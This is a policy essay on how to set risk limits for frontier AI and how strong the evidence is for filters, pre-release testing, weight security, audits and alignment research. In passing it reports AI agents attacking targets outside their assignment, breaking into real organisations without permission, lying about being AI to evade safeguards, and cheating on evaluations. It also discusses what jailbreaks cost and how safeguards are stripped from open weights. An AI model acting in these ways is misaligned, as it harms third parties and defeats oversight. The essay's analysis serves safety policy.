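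Regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. A Dutch guideline for chemical sites allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people or more, and the allowed chance falls 100-fold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The guideline was never meant for extinction, but extended to 8.2 billion deaths it would allow a chance of about 1 in 70 billion trillion a year. No one could show that any powerful technology met that limit. When the loss is large enough, a strict limit forbids every technology, which is as unhelpful as expected value approving any spending.

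How regulators check these limits matters as much as the numbers. Aircraft engineers test parts until they know how often each one fails, then multiply the rates to find how often independent failures will coincide. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out in this way, so aviation regulators specify how carefully developers must write and test it instead of accepting a failure rate for it.

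The calculation also depends on engineers correctly judging how severe a failure would be. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Experience has corrected estimates of nuclear accident risk. American regulators aim for less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years and five had melted down, or one every 2,900 years. Three of the five were at Fukushima and had the same cause, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the worldwide risk was higher than the American target. There is no such record for correcting estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

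### Limits for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether AI companies should adopt risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of a harm. A risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model causes 1,000 deaths. They distinguished these from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. They found that companies set capability thresholds and didn't seem to use risk thresholds.

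They argue that risk thresholds have a better foundation, because a dangerous capability matters only if it leads to harm, but that capability thresholds are easier to check. They recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. They would prefer regulators to set the risk thresholds eventually.

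Working backward requires the same guesses. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an outbreak that its model helped cause, and believes that 100 people a year would try to start one. The company can then stay within that limit only if each person has at most about a 1 in 1 million chance of succeeding with the model's help. It can test whether the model helps a novice in a laboratory, as the randomized trial did, but it has to guess how many people would try.

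The rules and policies that followed still focused mostly on capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which risks they will accept and define tiers of danger for each kind of risk. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. The code doesn't set a probability of death or disaster, and companies choose their own tiers.

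OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, based on how much a model could add to the danger. It doesn't specify how likely severe harm must be before a model is too risky to release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model with extra safeguards and its most dangerous abilities restricted.

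xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers in its 2025 policy. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test set. That is a limit the company can measure, but it is a rate of refusals, and the danger also depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer.

Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A firm limit is supposed to hold whatever the consequences, but Anthropic decided that the drawbacks of pausing on its own were too great.

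### Using a limit without a measured probability

A limit still works when every credible estimate falls on the same side of it. If a government set the limit at a 1 in 1 million yearly risk of death for each person, the superforecasters and the AI experts would agree that the risk from AI exceeds it. If it set the limit at 1 in 10,000, the superforecasters would put the risk below the limit and the experts would put it above. The result would then depend on whose estimates the government used, and a company allowed to pick its own forecasters could get the result it wanted.

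Forecasters also estimate the danger from all AI together, whereas a regulator has to decide about one model at a time. Suppose companies release 50 models a year, and the total risk may not exceed 1 in 1 million. Dividing that equally would allow each model a risk of 1 in 50 million. No test could show that a model meets such a limit, and equal shares make little sense because most of the danger probably comes from the few most capable models. If each model were instead allowed a risk of 1 in 1 million, the total might be 50 times the limit.

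Chemical regulators have faced a similar difficulty. Nobody can observe a 1 in 1 million lifetime risk of cancer, because it is too small to detect among cancers from other causes. Scientists give rats or mice large doses, count the tumors, and usually draw a straight line down to the small doses people receive. The line may be wrong, and officials often choose it because it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. But everyone uses the same procedure, so a company can't pass by choosing a forecaster who gives a lower estimate.

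AI regulators could adopt a convention of this kind. They already have test results that might serve the same purpose as the rat studies, such as the 29.2 percent of runs in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. But they have no agreed way to get from a result like that to a probability of real harm. Extrapolating would also be harder than it was for the chemical regulators, who could at least start from animals that had developed cancer, because the AI catastrophe in question has never happened.

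## Which AI safety measures can be shown to reduce risk?

The growth in security spending as a whole failed Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit test, as did air marshals, but cockpit doors passed. A government can also judge AI safety measures separately and buy the cheap, effective ones first. It can do this without knowing the chance of a catastrophe, because if two measures work against the same danger, the one that removes more of the risk per dollar is the better purchase whatever the baseline risk is. But it does need some evidence of what each measure achieves, and for five of the most discussed AI measures that evidence ranges from fairly good to almost none.

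### Filters against misuse

A filter is a program that checks requests to a model and the model's answers, and blocks those that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Attackers try to get past it with jailbreaks, which are requests phrased so that the filter misses them. The most useful to an attacker is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

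In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on attacks that Anthropic invited against its filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses in the older filters in 695,000 queries, and the four worst took an average of 27 hours each to find. A new design, which reads each answer together with the request behind it, had two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. That is less than half the old rate, but with so few weaknesses, chance alone would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the final version is better, because nobody got all eight answers in the detail that an unprotected model gives, in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

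Anthropic's older filters added 23 percent to the computing cost of running the model and refused about 1 in 260 ordinary requests. The final version adds roughly 1 percent and refuses about 1 in 2,000.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked many companies' safeguards. It reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times more expert effort on one model than on another released six months earlier. Good filters therefore make misuse harder but not impossible. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes measuring filters by how many dollars an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. At $150 an hour, 27 hours of work comes to about $4,000 and 1,700 hours to $255,000.

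Nobody has measured how many attacks the extra expense of AI safeguards prevents. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), 89.6 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from chatbots despite the safeguards. Filters against hacking have the further problem that people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

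### What a filter buys when open models are close behind

A blocked attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without going through a company. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap may be longer for hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

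A filter on closed models therefore limits attackers to roughly what those models could do four to seven months ago. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, an attacker four months behind can automate tasks half as long as the newest models can, and one seven months behind can automate tasks about 30 percent as long.

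Suppose criminals would do $1 billion of damage a year with unfiltered closed models and $700 million with the best open ones (both figures are invented). If every blocked criminal switches to an open model, a perfect filter on the closed models prevents $300 million of damage. It prevents more only if some criminals give up. Similarly, a barrier outside one building does more good if the bomber goes home than if he attacks the building next door.

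Switching from a closed model to an open-weight one costs little. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with a leading closed model, and estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

A filter that delays attacks by four months may still be very useful if software makers spend that time repairing their products. If they don't, the same attacks happen four months later. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Faster updates help against such attacks, but a filter on closed models does not.

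Developers of open models can add safeguards too, although skilled users can remove them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that such safeguards are still worth having if, other things being equal, the casual misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they delay. If casual misusers would do $500 million of harm a year and safeguards deter 40 percent of it, the gain is $200 million. If the safeguards also cost defenders 5 percent of protective work worth $2 billion, the net gain is $100 million. At 15 percent, they do more harm than good. The cost to defenders is real, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

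A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is nothing for a jailbreak to extract. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without text on sensitive biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). The models got worse at viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect people, but further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of only about $80 even for the largest model. That figure excludes the skill and data an attacker would need, and a protein model does a different job from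 a chatbot. Still, someone who can't afford a $255,000 jailbreak may be able to pay for this kind of retraining.

*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the makers of biological design software could build in safeguards that block AI agents. The safeguards failed, largely because several leading models lied about being AI or concealed it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) warns that coding agents could help people modify such software or build their own.

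### Testing before release

Testing lowers risk only by changing what the developer does, as it probably did when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra. Developers also test their own models, so government testers should get credit only for the problems that the companies would have missed or ignored. The computing is cheap, and most of a testing institute's budget presumably goes to staff. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take a human expert about 20 hours, but ten runs cost around $850 per model at the closed models' prices.

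Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI says that some of the latest models are at the limit of what its shorter hacking tests can measure. It caps how much text a model may process in these tests, because without the cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a result. AISI accepts that the capped scores understate the models' abilities. Cheating inflates scores, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found some cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

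In biology, the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on the task being tested. In Zhang's study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The multiplier in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was only about 1.4. These multipliers measure different things, but a developer who relied on the computer tasks would have expected AI to help much more than it did in the laboratory. Heavier users of AI in the laboratory did no better on the cell-growing task, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the chatbot. Tests on novices can also make a model look safer than it is, because the chatbots in Zhang's study often did better alone than the novices using them.

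Tests for bad behavior have missed serious cases. After its models broke into real organizations, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misbehavior that severe.

### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would have the model without the developer's filters, which run on the developer's own computers, and could train it to stop refusing harmful requests. AISI describes the loss of these safeguards as permanent when a company publishes a model's weights, and theft would have the same effect. Protecting the weights therefore also preserves the value of the developer's spending on filters.

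The short lag between closed and open models limits the damage from a theft, just as it limits the value of a filter. Thieves gain a few months' lead over people who wait for an open model of the same ability. That lead would be larger after a sudden jump in closed models, such as the one AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will match that jump.

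Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any security measure lowers the chance that a model's weights are stolen, and developers generally don't reveal what they spend on security. They would guard the weights without any law, but probably less than the danger justifies, because much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

### Audits and incident reports

A legal duty to report accidents could lower risk by letting companies learn from each other's mistakes. After its own incidents, Anthropic added a test that gives a model a hacking exercise set up wrongly, so that no permitted solution exists. The model should give up, but a badly behaved one may attack something outside the exercise. Any developer who reads Anthropic's account can run the same test without first having a break-in of its own.

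No one has counted how many accidents such reports prevent. Some companies publish them voluntarily, but others may not, particularly if the victim doesn't know who was responsible. Requiring reports also can't reveal accidents that a company hasn't noticed. For example, the OpenAI staff running the hacking test didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face at first.

Audits share the weakness of the tests that auditors use. An outsider with Anthropic's tools might well have missed what Anthropic missed, though an outsider has less reason to explain away a worrying result. Several leading companies already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so a law would add most at companies that refuse, and nothing for models outside its scope. The Next Web says the White House's voluntary review of hacking risk reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Complying with laws that require little more than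 paperwork would be cheap.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers can now measure its effect on how the systems behave in tests, and in one large experiment AI agents did the alignment research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user who is wrong, all of which already had public tests. For each behavior, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents then saw the model's scores on three to five tests and tried again. The researchers kept an extra test hidden from the agents.

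On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods the agents carried forward still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

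The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues admit. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favors a lucky score. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a better score.

The agents' clearest advantage is cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs $960 per problem, not counting the chips.

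It is harder to say how much risk this removes. Chen and colleagues also had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, and the result scored 65 percent in an audit of its behavior. The version Anthropic released, after its usual training, scored 72 percent but took far more data to train. So far, the agents have achieved most of what the usual training does with far less data, but they have not produced a better-behaved model than customers would have received without them.

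Closing 85 percent of the gap on a deception test also doesn't remove 85 percent of the danger from deceptive AI. The agents need a test to measure their progress, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures don't have one. The behavior that Anthropic's checks missed was one of these failures. All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, two as staff or fellows, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment yet. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), by another team in the same fellowship, reports a similar result with a different agent, which reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

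### Measures that can raise risk

Testing has already done harm. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability, as did an incident at AISI in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says more work remains. An analyst should subtract the damage from such accidents when calculating the benefit of testing.

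Alignment research can backfire by making AI more useful. Suppose a new method halves the chance that an agent does something harmful in each task. If companies then trust the agent enough to give it three times as many tasks, the number of harmful acts rises by half. The companies may still be better off because they get three times the work, even though the public faces more risk. Research on supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to guide it. People would need this kind of training method to control very capable AI, but it would also let companies use such AI sooner.

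A further risk of automated research is that an agent that can raise safety scores can probably raise ability scores too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than ability because feedback on ability is easier to get. They checked that their methods didn't make the models noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but that doesn't show how much more capable the same agents could make the models if told to.

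National rules can also shift development elsewhere. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies. If an American rule delayed every closed American model by two months and the Chinese companies kept their pace, the four-month lead would shrink to two. But some of those companies may keep up partly by training on the answers of leading American models (distillation), in which case the delay would slow them too. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A reporting requirement that doesn't delay models gives companies little reason to move.

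### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is strongest for filters on closed models. People have tried hard to break them, AISI has independently tested how well they hold up, and their cost is known. Alignment research has the next strongest evidence because Chen and colleagues compared many methods on hidden tests, though they measured behavior in those tests rather than harm. There is good evidence about what pre-release tests detect and some evidence of embarrassing misses, but little about how often the tests change a decision.

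The case for securing model weights rests mostly on argument. It is well established that safeguards are easy to remove once someone has the weights, but not that any particular protection prevents theft. The case for audits and reporting laws rests on a plausible mechanism and a few examples. The table lists the measures in that order.

| Measure | Missing number | Experiment that would supply it |
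|---|---|---|
| Filters on closed models | Share of would-be attackers whom the filter stops, after switching | Repeat the laboratory trial with four groups, using the internet only, a filtered model, an unfiltered one and an open one |
| Alignment research | Fall in harmful acts during real work | Give some of a company's AI agents the new training at random, then compare unauthorized actions |
| Testing before release | Share of dangerous models that testers catch | Plant faults in some models and have testers look for them without knowing which |
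| Weight security | Fall in the chance of theft | Pay teams to steal a decoy model under different levels of protection, and record the time and money they need |
| Audits and incident reports | Repeat accidents prevented | Share some incident reports at once and others after three months, then compare how soon other developers fix the same fault |

Some of these would be hard to run. The laboratory trial's 153 participants were too few to reliably detect a doubling of the odds. Doing so would take 300 to 400 people in each group, or well over 1,000 in all. An experiment on incident reports could detect only a large effect, because there are only about ten leading developers. The planted faults and the decoy model look much easier. AISI has already run a game with planted faults, in which it tested ten ways of spotting models that hide their abilities.

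This order ranks the measures by strength of evidence, which can differ a lot from their value. It is easier to measure how long a jailbreak takes than to measure thefts prevented, so a government that funded only proven measures would put money into filters and might neglect the security of model weights. A stolen model would then run without any of those filters. It would be sensible to fund a security test with decoy weights before deciding how much to spend on guarding the real ones.
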